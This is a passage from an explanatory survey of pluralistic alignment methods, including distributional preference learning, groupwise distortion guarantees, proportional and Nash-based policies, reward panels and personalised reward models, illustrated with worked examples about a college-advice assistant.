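Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which estimates the spread of opinion about each answer. In one version the model gives every answer a mean utility μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

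P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version divides the probability among a fixed list of utility levels. More data doesn't make the spread vanish, because it stands for differences between people or circumstances and not for uncertainty about a true value.

The spread also gives a test for hidden disagreement:

r² = variance of the means across answers / (that variance + average variance within answers).

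An r² near 1 indicates that the answer accounts for most of the variation in utility. In the A-or-B example, the true utilities give an r² of about 0.005, because the two means differ by only 0.2 while opinions about each answer differ widely. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the test on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The first version of the model gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that the method detected the mixture without labels. But a low r² doesn't identify a neglected group, since careless choices also lower it.

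Developers can use the estimated spread by scoring each answer at a low quantile of its distribution instead of at its mean. In the experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with the 1% quantile on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model fitted to the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the jailbreaks. The second version of distributional preference learning preferred it for 32.1% when scoring at the mean, but only 13.4% at the low quantile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either score, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

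This method resembles max-min, because an answer that some people find terrible gets a low score even if most people like it. But it scores each answer separately, so it can't detect whether the same people lose every time. The disagreement in the test also came from two labelling instructions that each covered half the data, which is easier to detect than disagreement from a small minority.

### Guarantees for every group at once

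When everyone shares a single policy, protecting one group limits what the others can get. A group's distortion is the utility of its own best fixed policy divided by the utility it receives. In the A-or-B example, if each group gets zero utility from the answer it likes less, the max-min policy has a distortion of 1.2 for the majority and 6 for the minority, and no single policy can bring both below 2.

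*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids this limit by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. This is simple when each person belongs to one group. When groups overlap, as those based on age and income do, a separate policy for every combination could mean 2^K policies for K groups, each with very little data. The paper's algorithm instead keeps one candidate policy per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the candidates for her groups. After she compares two answers, the algorithm updates those candidates and their weights.

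With enough data, every group's distortion is at most 2.34 (for β ≈ 4.6), which Gölz and colleagues proved is the best possible guarantee for a whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. Each group has its own benchmark, so nobody has to compare one group's utility with another's, which avoids much of the trouble with max-min.

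Protecting a small group still requires many users, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. It grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. For one prompt with four possible answers and six groups, the theorem requires about 200,000 comparisons from a group to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no fixed alternative would beat the policy within that group by more than 55 to 45. If the group makes up 2% of users, collecting that many comparisons takes about ten million users.

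The algorithm needed far less in practice. Brodkey and colleagues took ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, turned them into one simulated comparison per person, and tested six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Under the algorithm, the worst-served group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which serves everyone the same mixture, and 1.12 when picking a coffee at random. Nash learning, which learned from the whole population, raised average utility but left several groups worse off than a random choice would have. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas, and the figures were 1.07 for the algorithm, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for a random choice.

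These results depend on which groups the researchers named in advance. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement, with the help of a reserved sample, and had seen the data before. A group left off the list has no guarantee of its own, and its members can do badly inside a larger group that does well on average. Zhong and colleagues likewise assume someone else has already decided which groups to list, how to weight them and whose preferences are admissible.

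## The case for representing views in proportion to their support

A max-min policy or a groupwise guarantee protects only the groups that someone has listed, while proportional representation needs no list. Its defenders hold that when a question divides people, a system's answers should reflect the spread of views, so a view that 20% of people hold shapes about 20% of what the system produces. Many parliaments allocate seats to parties on the same principle. Proportional representation also avoids comparing one person's utility with another's, because each person counts once, however strongly they feel.

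One argument for representing views proportionally is that when opinion splits 51–49, a system that always gives the more popular answer never gives almost half of people the answer they prefer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, add that such a system is fragile, since a tiny shift in opinion around the halfway mark reverses every answer. Another argument is that some users rely on a system to find out what other people want. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90–10 or 20–80, and a system that always produces the majority's choice doesn't provide those proportions.

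### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a system to reflect disagreement, which Sorensen then used as the framework for his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025). *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

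- Overton pluralism means that one answer covers all the reasonable positions, here all three. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
- Distributional pluralism means that answers vary as the population does. Over many requests, the system argues for the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.
- Steerable pluralism means that the system adopts a view on request. A user might ask it to put access for people with limited mobility first, and it then reasons from that priority.

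The choice between kinds of pluralism matters a great deal to a small group. If 2% of residents hold a fourth view, distributional pluralism puts it in 2% of answers, while Overton pluralism includes it in every answer if somebody judges it reasonable. Under steerable pluralism, the model expresses the view whenever those residents ask for it, however few they are, but not otherwise.

### Shares of people and shares of choices

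The simplest way to give answers in proportion to their support is to pick a person at random and give her favourite answer. Social choice theorists call this random dictatorship. In the A-or-B example, where 80% of students prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 5, this rule gives A 80% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues propose a different target. Their matching regularisation aims for a policy that gives each answer y to a prompt x with probability

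π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / (sum of exp(r(x, z)) over all answers z).

With two answers, matching regularisation aims to reproduce the pooled choice rate, whatever the starting model prefers. In the A-or-B example, the fitted lead of 0.35 therefore means giving A 59% of the time. Ordinary RLHF with λ = 1 gives the same result when the starting model gives both answers equally often.

To find a training objective with this solution, replace the KL penalty with an unknown term R(π) and maximise the average of r + R(π). At the best policy, r + R(π) + π·R′(π) has the same value for every answer. The target policy also requires r to equal log π plus a constant. Together these conditions make the derivative of π·R(π) equal to −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

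R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two constants don't affect which policy is best. The remaining term, the average of −log π, is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its answers are. Training therefore maximises reward plus entropy.

Xiao and colleagues point out that the same policy solves a game against an opponent who can lower the rewards, as long as the sum of exp(reduction) over all answers stays within a fixed limit. If a policy always gives A, the opponent can use nearly all of that limit to lower A's reward, so the policy does better by spreading out its answers.

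The difference between 80% and 59% arises because majority students prefer A only slightly and sometimes pick B. Matching choices therefore gives the minority's answer 41% of the probability, about twice the minority's share of the population. Some readers will see this as an advantage because it lets strength of preference count, but the effect depends on which group is close to indifferent. If the majority preferred A by 5 and the minority preferred B by 1, B would get only 15%. To reach 80–20, developers would first have to remove the noise in students' choices, for instance by asking each student the same question many times and keeping her most frequent answer.

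Matching is also sensitive to wording. The formula gives every string of text its own share, so if A comes in three equally good wordings and B in one, A's total rises from 59% to 81%, although nobody's opinion has changed. The problem is worse in real language because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, and the entropy term rewards a model for producing them. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to the small model OPT-1.3B, its perplexity, which is low for natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. They fixed this by penalising meaningless text heavily and applying the entropy term only to the rest. With this fix, the divergence between the model's answers and the reward model's distribution was 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, about 41% and 29% lower than after standard RLHF.

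### Estimating first choices from comparisons

Random dictatorship has a different difficulty because pairwise comparisons don't reveal people's favourites. In the earlier example with three answers, where people always pick what they prefer, the bold answer is the favourite of 60% of people, the safe one of 30% and the plain one of 10%. A population where those shares are 50%, 40% and 10% can produce exactly the same result on every pair, so no method that uses only pairwise rates can tell the two populations apart.

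Kim and colleagues work with what the comparisons do reveal. Anyone whose favourite is y picks y over every rival, so the share of people with that favourite can't exceed y's worst result against any rival. Call this upper limit u(y). In the three-answer example, the limits are 0.6 for bold, 0.4 for safe and 0.1 for plain. Their method, population-proportional alignment, gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit:

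π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all answers).

The limits add up to 1.1, so the policy gives the bold answer 55% of the time, the safe one 36% and the plain one 9%.

This policy is the developer's best choice in a game where an opponent picks any first-choice shares within the limits. The developer's score is the smallest ratio of an answer's probability to its share of first choices. (Kim and colleagues' formula uses the largest ratio, but a policy that always gave one answer could then score best, so they must mean the smallest.) The guaranteed ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the limits, which is 0.91 here, so every group gets its favourite at least 91% as often as exact proportionality would require. With only two answers, the limits add up to 1 and the match is exact. If the comparisons are noisy, though, the method matches the noisy rates, so it gives A 59% in the A-or-B example too.

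The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on pairwise rates can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations. Results are typically better. When they tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the worst-represented group of fans got 49% of its share on average. The policy's films were less popular than RLHF's, beating a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF, but RLHF gave at least one group nothing.

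The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on invented preferences between ten colours. Their method gave the worst-represented colour only 9% of its share, though DPO gave it almost none. On a general set of prompts, with simulated groups that differed in expertise, the worst-represented group got 14% of its share with their method, barely more than the 13% it got with DPO. Another language model sorted the answers into groups, which added noise to the measurement.

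Proportional rules also reduce the reward for misreporting preferences. Under Kim and colleagues' policy, a group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, whatever it reports. That limit is loose, since it lets a group with a 20% share raise its favourite's probability to as much as 60%. RLHF without a penalty has no such limit.

### Nash learning and majority cycles

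Nash learning from human feedback also treats training as a game, but proportionality plays no part in it. Two players each submit a policy, the game draws one answer from each, and a player's payoff is the pooled probability that people prefer her answer. Training looks for the policy with the best worst-case payoff:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

For a single prompt and without a KL penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average. This policy has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility, but it can ignore a minority completely. In the A-or-B example, A wins 59% of comparisons. A policy that sometimes gives B loses on average to one that always gives A, so the solution gives A every time.

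*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds generally. If there are no ties, Nash learning gives only one answer exactly when a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. It mixes answers only when every answer loses to some other answer, which requires a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three answers as x, y, z, another third as y, z, x, and the rest as z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x, so Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. But if a majority prefers a fourth answer to each of these three, the policy gives only the fourth, despite the cycle.

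| Rule | A, in the A-or-B example | Bold | Safe | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 59% | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Matching regularisation | 59% | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| RLHF, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The A-or-B column assumes noisy choices with β = 1, and the other columns assume that people always pick what they prefer.

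Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about Nash learning than these examples would suggest. They conclude that it can preserve minority preferences without extra regularisation. In their model, labelers rank the answers at random, and every answer's popularity stays within a fixed range. As the number of answers grows, the chance that one of them beats all the others falls towards zero, so Nash learning almost always produces a mix of answers.

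This result depends heavily on the assumption that rankings are random. People agree about a lot, and a clearly better answer can beat every rival. Mixing also doesn't guarantee that a minority's answer will be included. Suppose 80% of students want advice about essays, but their majority preferences among three versions of it form a cycle. The other 20% want the Pell Grant answer and are evenly split on the essay versions. Nash learning gives each essay version a third of the time and never mentions the grant, because the grant answer loses to every essay version by 80 to 20.

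A KL penalty softens the result. From a starting model that gives A and B equally often, Nash learning with λ = 0.1 gives A 70% of the time. This figure is a compromise with the starting model and isn't meant to match any group's share. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey one advantage over reward-based training: adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change a maximal lottery, although adding a near-copy can.

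Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both always choose the majority's winner and guarantee each group some fixed part of its share. In the 51–49 split, for example, always choosing the winner leaves the 49% with nothing. They offer a version of their method with a setting that moves gradually from one aim to the other, but developers still have to choose the setting.

### A small set of reward functions that vote

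All of these methods produce a single policy. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train several reward functions, each with a weight, and then a separate policy for each. The reward functions act like a small panel of voters. For any two answers, the panel's vote for the first is the total weight of the reward functions that score it higher. The panel is ε-pairwise calibrated if

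average of (panel's vote for y over z − share of people who prefer y to z)² ≤ ε,

where the average is over prompts and pairs of answers from the starting model. Developers don't need to know who belongs to which group, or even which choices came from the same person. They do need several people's votes on each pair, and not just the majority's verdict.

If students always pick the answer they prefer, a panel for the college assistant could have one reward function that favours A, with weight 0.8, and another that favours B, with weight 0.2. Each reward function represents a coherent point of view, and a policy trained on it gives consistent advice. A single high-entropy policy might instead mix the two views within one answer.

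A panel doesn't have to be large. If k people are drawn at random and given equal votes, their expected squared error on a pair where a share p of the population prefers the first answer is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some panel must do at least as well as this average, so 25 members are enough for ε = 0.01, regardless of the population's size. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with a panel size proportional to 1/ε. But they prove that finding a perfectly calibrated panel is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with all the pairwise rates known.

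A panel can have a low squared error and still exclude a minority. If it leaves out a group with share w but represents everyone else, its error on any pair is at most w. Leaving out 10% of people therefore produces a squared error of at most 0.01, so a panel can meet a standard of ε = 0.01 without including anyone who thinks as they do. A random panel of 25 has a 28% chance of containing no one from a group that makes up 5% of the population.

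Another theorem by Halpern and colleagues makes this worse. They want to exclude reward functions that represent extreme views, which they identify by how often each function disagrees with a randomly chosen person. They show that developers can remove the worst outliers without losing too much calibration. But if a 20% minority disagrees with the majority on every pair, the majority's reward function disagrees with a random person 20% of the time and the minority's 80% of the time. A rule that removes anything above three times the lowest achievable disagreement would remove only the minority's reward function. Real minorities agree with the majority on many things, which partly protects them, but the test can't distinguish dangerous views from unusual ones.

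Halpern and colleagues build the panel one reward function at a time. They fit the first to the observed vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, readjusting the weights after every step. They tested panels of up to eight on four datasets, one of which used scores from other models instead of human votes. The average majority in these datasets ranged from 63% to 84%. On new prompts, panels of two to four came closer to the observed splits than any single reward function could, and the improvement tapered off at around six. The panel members also ranked answers differently from each other.

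However, the comparison gives the panel an advantage. Halpern and colleagues assign a single reward function's whole vote to the answer it scores higher, so on a pair that splits 63–37 its squared error is at least 0.37², or 0.14. An ordinary reward model also gives a probability for each pair, which could be 0.63. The experiment therefore shows that a few reward functions can represent a split that one all-or-nothing vote can't, but not that they predict splits better than standard reward modelling does. Halpern and colleagues also didn't train the separate language models, but approximated them by using each reward function to choose among 100 sampled answers.

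### What a random answer does for the person who gets it

Developers could use a panel for distributional pluralism by picking one of its policies at random for each request. The problem is that a student who asks for help then gets an answer chosen by lottery. If students split 80–20 in favor of A, always giving A suits 80% of them. Giving A 80% of the time suits a majority student with probability 0.8 and a minority student with probability 0.2, or 68% of students on average. The low-income student hears about the Pell Grant one time in five, and four in five mentions of it go to students who didn't want it.

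Averaging utility leads to a similar conclusion. In the A-or-B example, average utility changes in a straight line as A's share goes from 0% to 100%, so some single answer is always at least as good as any mixture. A defender of mixtures can reply that developers often don't know which answer that is, and that a mixture avoids the worst mistake. Halpern and colleagues recommend random sampling mainly for creative work such as stories and images, where variety is valuable in itself and a user can ask again. That seems right, but random sampling is much harder to defend for advice that someone will act on once.

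Proportionality also makes no sense for questions with a correct answer. If 20% of people wrongly believe that a medicine is safe, a system shouldn't tell a fifth of its users to take it. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinions or preferences. This partly answers the objection, but someone has to decide which prompts qualify. Comparison data can't be used to decide this, because it doesn't separate mistakes from real disagreement. Many questions also involve both facts and values, such as whether to expand car-free streets, which depends partly on what people value and partly on what happens to traffic.

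Halpern and colleagues doubt that their method suits the most contested and sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than one that reflects the population's views. They add that frequent refusals make a system less useful and that an answer that seems neutral can still be slanted. The method is therefore best suited to questions of taste, style and ordinary practical disagreement.

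### Whose views the answers match

Wu and Bodhwani warn that a diverse answer can still include positions that nobody in the relevant population holds. For example, a language model asked for five views on car-free streets will produce five, even if residents hold only three. The remedy is to collect the positions from people, or at least have people confirm them, before scoring an answer on how many it covers.

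Matching the population's overall split isn't enough either. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that reverses the two groups still matches the overall rate of 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. This does no harm if the model only samples answers for the general public, but a lot if a user asks for one group's view. Passing a distributional test therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will pass a steerable one.

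Even an accurate system gives a group of 2% only 2% of the answers, whether its members are mildly annoyed by the other 98% or can't afford college without the missing information. Defenders of max-min object to this disregard for stakes. A defender of proportionality can answer that giving a small group a veto would be worse, and that no one has shown how to measure stakes fairly. That answer is reasonable for disputes about taste but poor for the Pell Grant, where the majority would lose little.

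### Several answers side by side

Showing several answers at once avoids much of this. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a system could query every policy in the panel and present the results as a slate, or condense them into one statement. A slate does much better than a lottery here because every student sees both A and B. The low-income student always learns about the grant, and the others only have to skip a few lines.

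A slate has a limited number of places, so proportionality again matters in deciding who gets one. If each of five places represents a fifth of the population, a group of 20% can claim one, but a group of 5% can't. The order matters too, because people read the top of a list first. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) defines a fair order by counting the pairs of answers that the list ranks the same way as each group. Five answers form ten pairs, so if 40% of people share a ranking, the final list should match their order on at least four pairs. This number is rounded down, so a group of 5% is again entitled to none. Overton pluralism has no minimum group size, but someone must decide which views are reasonable. It can also mislead people, because a view held by 2% looks as popular as any other unless the system states how many people hold each view.

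Slates don't help when a system has to choose a single option, such as which restaurant to book or which application to submit, and Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one choice can be useful in such cases. Slates also leave users to work out which answer applies to them. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may not realise that the second answer is the relevant one, whereas an assistant given her family's income could have put that answer first.

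## The case for adapting to each user or group

In the A-or-B example, an assistant that can tell which kind of student is asking can give each one the answer she prefers. If each student's less-liked answer counts as 0, always giving A yields an average utility of 0.8·1 = 0.8, and always giving B, the Pell Grant answer, yields 0.2·5 = 1.0. Giving each student her preferred answer yields 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8.

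This policy also meets the rival objectives. Neither group could do better under any other policy, so no other policy can score higher on a max-min objective, wherever one puts the zero point. A makes up 80% of the answers, as proportionality requires, and goes only to students who want it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, calls personalisation a Pareto improvement because users with minority preferences gain and nobody else has to lose.

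Separate reward models also preserve the strength of preferences. A model trained only on the minority's choices gives B a fitted lead of log(0.9933/0.0067), or 5, which is the true margin. The logistic function obscures that strength only when people with different margins share one score.

But the assistant has to know which group a student belongs to. Suppose it estimates the probability that a student is in the minority as q. Giving B then has an expected utility of 5q and giving A has an expected utility of 1 − q, so average utility favours B whenever q is above one in six. Max-min and proportional rules would set different thresholds, so the choice of objective still matters for every user whose group the system can't identify.

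In this example, a few choices are enough to show which group a student probably belongs to. Before she chooses, she has a 20% chance of being in the minority. Picking B over A once raises that to 48%, and picking B in three independent comparisons of this kind raises it to 93%. If her first choice is A instead, the chance falls from 20% to about 0.2%. This calculation assumes the system already knows what the two groups want. Real methods have to learn the kinds of preference and each user's own preferences from the same data.

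### Inferring a hidden variable

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a latent variable z, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), trains two networks together. An encoder takes several comparisons from one person and outputs a mean and a variance for z. A reward model then scores answers given z, so that

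P(user picks A) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)).

To fit this model directly, developers would have to average the probability of each choice over every possible z, which is intractable. Jensen's inequality provides a substitute. Let p be a fixed starting distribution for z and q the encoder's distribution for one user. Then

log(average over p of P(choice | z)) ≥ average over q of log P(choice | z) − KL(q ‖ p).

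The inequality follows from rewriting the average on the left as an average over q of P(choice | z)·p/q. Because the logarithm is concave, moving it inside the average cannot raise the result. Training maximises the right-hand side, averaged over users. The KL term keeps the estimate for a user near the starting distribution unless her comparisons justify moving it.

Like MaxMin-RLHF, VPL requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no group labels. The policy can take z as an input alongside the prompt, so one model gives different users different answers. The variance also helps choose which question to ask a user next. Poddar and colleagues report that VPL predicted preferences 10–25% better than earlier methods on language datasets where users' preferences diverged.

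### A shared basis with personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each user her own weights on K shared basis reward functions, much as SharedRep-RLHF does for groups. Write R(x, y) for the list of K basis scores, c_i for user i's weights and n_i for the number of her comparisons. Training chooses R and all the weights to minimise

sum over users i of (1/n_i)·[sum over i's comparisons of −log σ(c_i·(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)))].

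The weights must be at least zero and add up to one. For a new user, the developers keep R fixed and estimate only her K weights, minimising the same logistic loss on her comparisons alone. New users supplied nine comparisons each in one of Bose and colleagues' tests, about four in another and 50 in a third. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites a result by Shenfeld and others that ten comparisons are enough. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies a similar factorisation inside the reward model, where each user's parameter changes are the product of a shared matrix and a personal one.

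LoRe's weights can't be negative, which is a problem when people want opposite things. With one basis function, it has to rank answers in the same order for everybody. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights. On simulated users who often disagreed, its method predicted 89% of choices with one basis function, while LoRe predicted 51%, about as good as guessing.

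The loss weights every user equally, so a minority has little influence on it, just as with the pooled loss. Suppose 60% of users care only about one quality, 35% only about a second and 5% only about a third, and the developers allow only two basis functions. A model that can't predict a group's choices at all can still keep that group's loss at 0.69 per comparison by scoring all answers equally. Leaving out the third quality therefore raises the average loss by at most 0.05·0.69, or 0.03, while leaving out the second could raise it by 0.24, so training drops the third.

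A new user who cares about that quality then can't get it, however many comparisons she supplies, because the developers adjust only her weights and no combination of the two remaining functions represents what she wants. More basis functions would help, but the rarest preferences would still have the least data. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove stronger guarantees for a shared representation when users' weights vary in every direction it contains. A rare group may be the only one whose weights vary in one of those directions.

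### One model for each group

Park and colleagues also analyse a less demanding option, which sorts users into clusters and fits one reward model per cluster. The clustering resembles that in MaxMin-RLHF, but each cluster can have its own policy instead of sharing one. Using many clusters leaves little data for each model and makes its estimates noisy, while using few means that each model averages over people who want different things.

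Averaging within clusters affects small groups most. If developers divide users into five equal clusters, a group that makes up 2% of the population can be at most 10% of any cluster, so its members are still outnumbered by at least nine to one. A separate cluster would solve this, but only if the developers notice the group and its members have supplied enough comparisons to fit a model.

### Users with rare preferences

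Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how personalised reward models treat such users. One test used a dataset in which each prompt has answers in five styles. They simulated 500 users and gave each a favourite style, with 60% favouring one style, 25% another, and 5% favouring each of the other three. In every comparison, the user preferred an answer in their favourite style to one in another style chosen at random. In a second test, they simulated 100 users by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models, and defined the minority as the 15% of users whose choices the others shared least. The figures are the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

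| Training | Styles: rare | Styles: common | Mixed scores: minority | Mixed scores: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | 31.5 | 78.8 | 56.7 | 87.9 |
| VPL | 30.9 | 77.2 | 50.3 | 86.7 |
| P-RLHF | 69.7 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 89.3 |
| P-RLHF, extra weight on the minority | 72.7 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 90.1 |
| PAFO | 74.5 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 91.1 |

For users with rare styles, VPL did no better than a single pooled reward. Both scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they learned the common styles and applied them to everyone. A model that always ranked the two common styles above the three rare ones would score 25% on average for the rare groups. VPL's overall accuracy of 70% hides much of this failure.

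P-RLHF did far better by learning a separate representation for every user. So personalisation can work for people with rare preferences, but calling a method personalised doesn't guarantee that it will. Further training on minority data alone raised accuracy for the rare styles to 82.7% but lowered it for the common ones to 49.4%. Zhao and colleagues' own method, PAFO, trains a specialist reward model for each group, then a single model to reproduce the specialists' margins. It needs group labels only during training.

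These users were simulated, had stable tastes and fell into sharply distinct groups. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test a shared-basis method such as LoRe, so the argument that a basis drops the rarest quality still needs a direct test.

### How much personalisation adds with real people

Any benefit from personalisation is hard to demonstrate on real comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people from 75 countries. It used data from 1,287 participants, with about six conversations each. A single pooled reward predicted 64.4% of choices, VPL 64.3% and LoRe 63.0%. The paper's own method, which learns starting weights that adapt quickly to a new user, reached 65.3%.

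LoRe's developers reported 71.0% on PRISM, against 62.5% for a pooled reward. Eldagla and colleagues write that a bug in the released preprocessing affected LoRe's published figures, citing private correspondence with the developers. The figures are therefore uncertain evidence for personalisation.

In a more direct test, Eldagla and colleagues split each user's reward into a population term, shared by everyone, and a personal term. They fitted this model to 200 people from Community Alignment, a five-country dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 new users, personal terms fitted to between 5 and 50 comparisons never beat the population term alone, and with only 5 they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The personal terms brought no reliable gain on PRISM either.

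The method works when users have strong personal preferences. On simulated users who often wanted opposite things, a user's own reward predicted 91% of choices, while a shared reward predicted 52%. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The null result is therefore less likely to be due to a lack of data, though the method could still have missed weaker preferences.

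People in these datasets may agree more than advocates of personalisation expect, or the features may not capture their differences. Eldagla and colleagues, like Bose and Cai, built their personal rewards on the internal representation of an existing reward model. If that model was trained on pooled preferences, its representation may already lack distinctions that matter to only a few people. The result is also an average over users, so a gain of 20 points for 1% of people would raise it by only 0.2 points, about the size of the uncertainty.

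Cai and colleagues argue that training for average performance neglects people with unusual needs, so their method gives more weight to users with a high loss. This raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users by less than one point, to about 38%, which is too little to settle whether neglect was the cause. Part of the low accuracy is due to chance. If the true accuracy were 65% for everybody and each person had 15 test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 43%.

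*P-GenRM* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It sorted PRISM users into groups of very different sizes. Its accuracy was 65.2% when each group had equal weight and 65.3% when each comparison had equal weight, so large groups had little advantage. But the method formed the groups by its own clustering, so a person who fits none of them is still counted in one.

### Where different answers aren't possible, or aren't wise

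Some decisions can't be adapted to each user because they have a single outcome for everyone, such as whether a city expands its car-free streets, or how an AI system moderates an online community or allocates donated organs. For such decisions, Freedman proposes a jury of personal reward models. Each model ranks the options, and a voting rule picks the winner. In her simulations, both the membership of the jury and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially. The explicit votes make the decision easier to check, but developers still have to choose an objective, such as majority rule or protection for the worst-off. The claim that personalisation helps some users without harming others also fails when one user's answer affects other people, as when someone asks for help harassing a neighbour.

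Adapting to demographic groups creates a different problem, because people in the same group can want different things. An assistant could skip the comparisons and give B to every student from a low-income family. If 30% of those students already have their funding settled and want help with essays, it would fail all of them. It could also suggest less ambitious colleges, because its training text associates poverty with lower expectations. Bose and colleagues warn that predefined categories can miss variation within groups, and prefer to learn from each person's choices. That reduces the problem, but if a user has made few comparisons, the assistant still assigns her the preferences typical of people who chose as she did. Gârbacea adds that systems can infer health, politics or finances from innocuous choices, so a student might reveal her family's income without meaning to.

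Personalisation can also reinforce what a user already thinks. A student may pick A a few times only because she has never heard of the Pell Grant. If the assistant then stops showing B, her later choices can't correct the mistake. Gârbacea argues more broadly that systems fitted to current preferences could create filter bubbles and discourage people from revising their values, though she supports this mostly by reasoning rather than measurement. She also points to a risk in the other direction, citing work by Abdulhai and others in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

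### Bounds on what may vary

Gârbacea's remedy is bounded personalisation, which sorts behaviour by whom it affects:

- Style, tone, length, format and level of expertise may adapt freely, because they mainly affect the user.
- Sensitive or value-laden topics, and answers to vulnerable people, may adapt only with safeguards such as transparency and user control.
- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties must stay the same for everyone, whatever a user prefers. A system should refuse some requests whoever makes them.

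Users should also be able to see, correct and delete what a system has inferred about them. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should behave cautiously or ask. Gârbacea would also require the system to show users some views they don't share, and treats this as a limit on how far it may maximise their satisfaction.

These rules handle the clear cases well, but they don't settle the Pell Grant case. An assistant that never mentions the grant to a student it believes to be rich hasn't said anything false, and Gârbacea lets it adapt emphasis. But if it has guessed wrong, the student could lose her place at college because of the omission. A sensible rule would be based on the harm a wrong guess could do as well as the topic, and would keep a line about the grant in every answer unless the student has said she doesn't need it.

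Developers could instead limit how far any user's reward departs from the population's. Eldagla and colleagues' training objective already contains a penalty of this kind, proportional to the squared size of the personal term, though it is meant to prevent overfitting. Such a penalty would be a poor safeguard because it would hardly affect people with ordinary tastes but would pull those with unusual needs back towards the average, whether or not their preferences harmed anyone.

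Setting limits by topic avoids that problem, but someone has to decide which topics belong in which category. Gârbacea would leave that decision to transparent deliberation whose results people can contest, much as legal systems set common rules for citizens with different values.

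## The case for agreed norms instead of pooled preferences

Deliberation of that kind could set the target of training as well as the limits on personalisation. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that it should, because no way of combining preferences aims at the right thing. They want each AI system to follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree to. Preferences would then be evidence about those standards, not something to maximise.

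### What a preference leaves out

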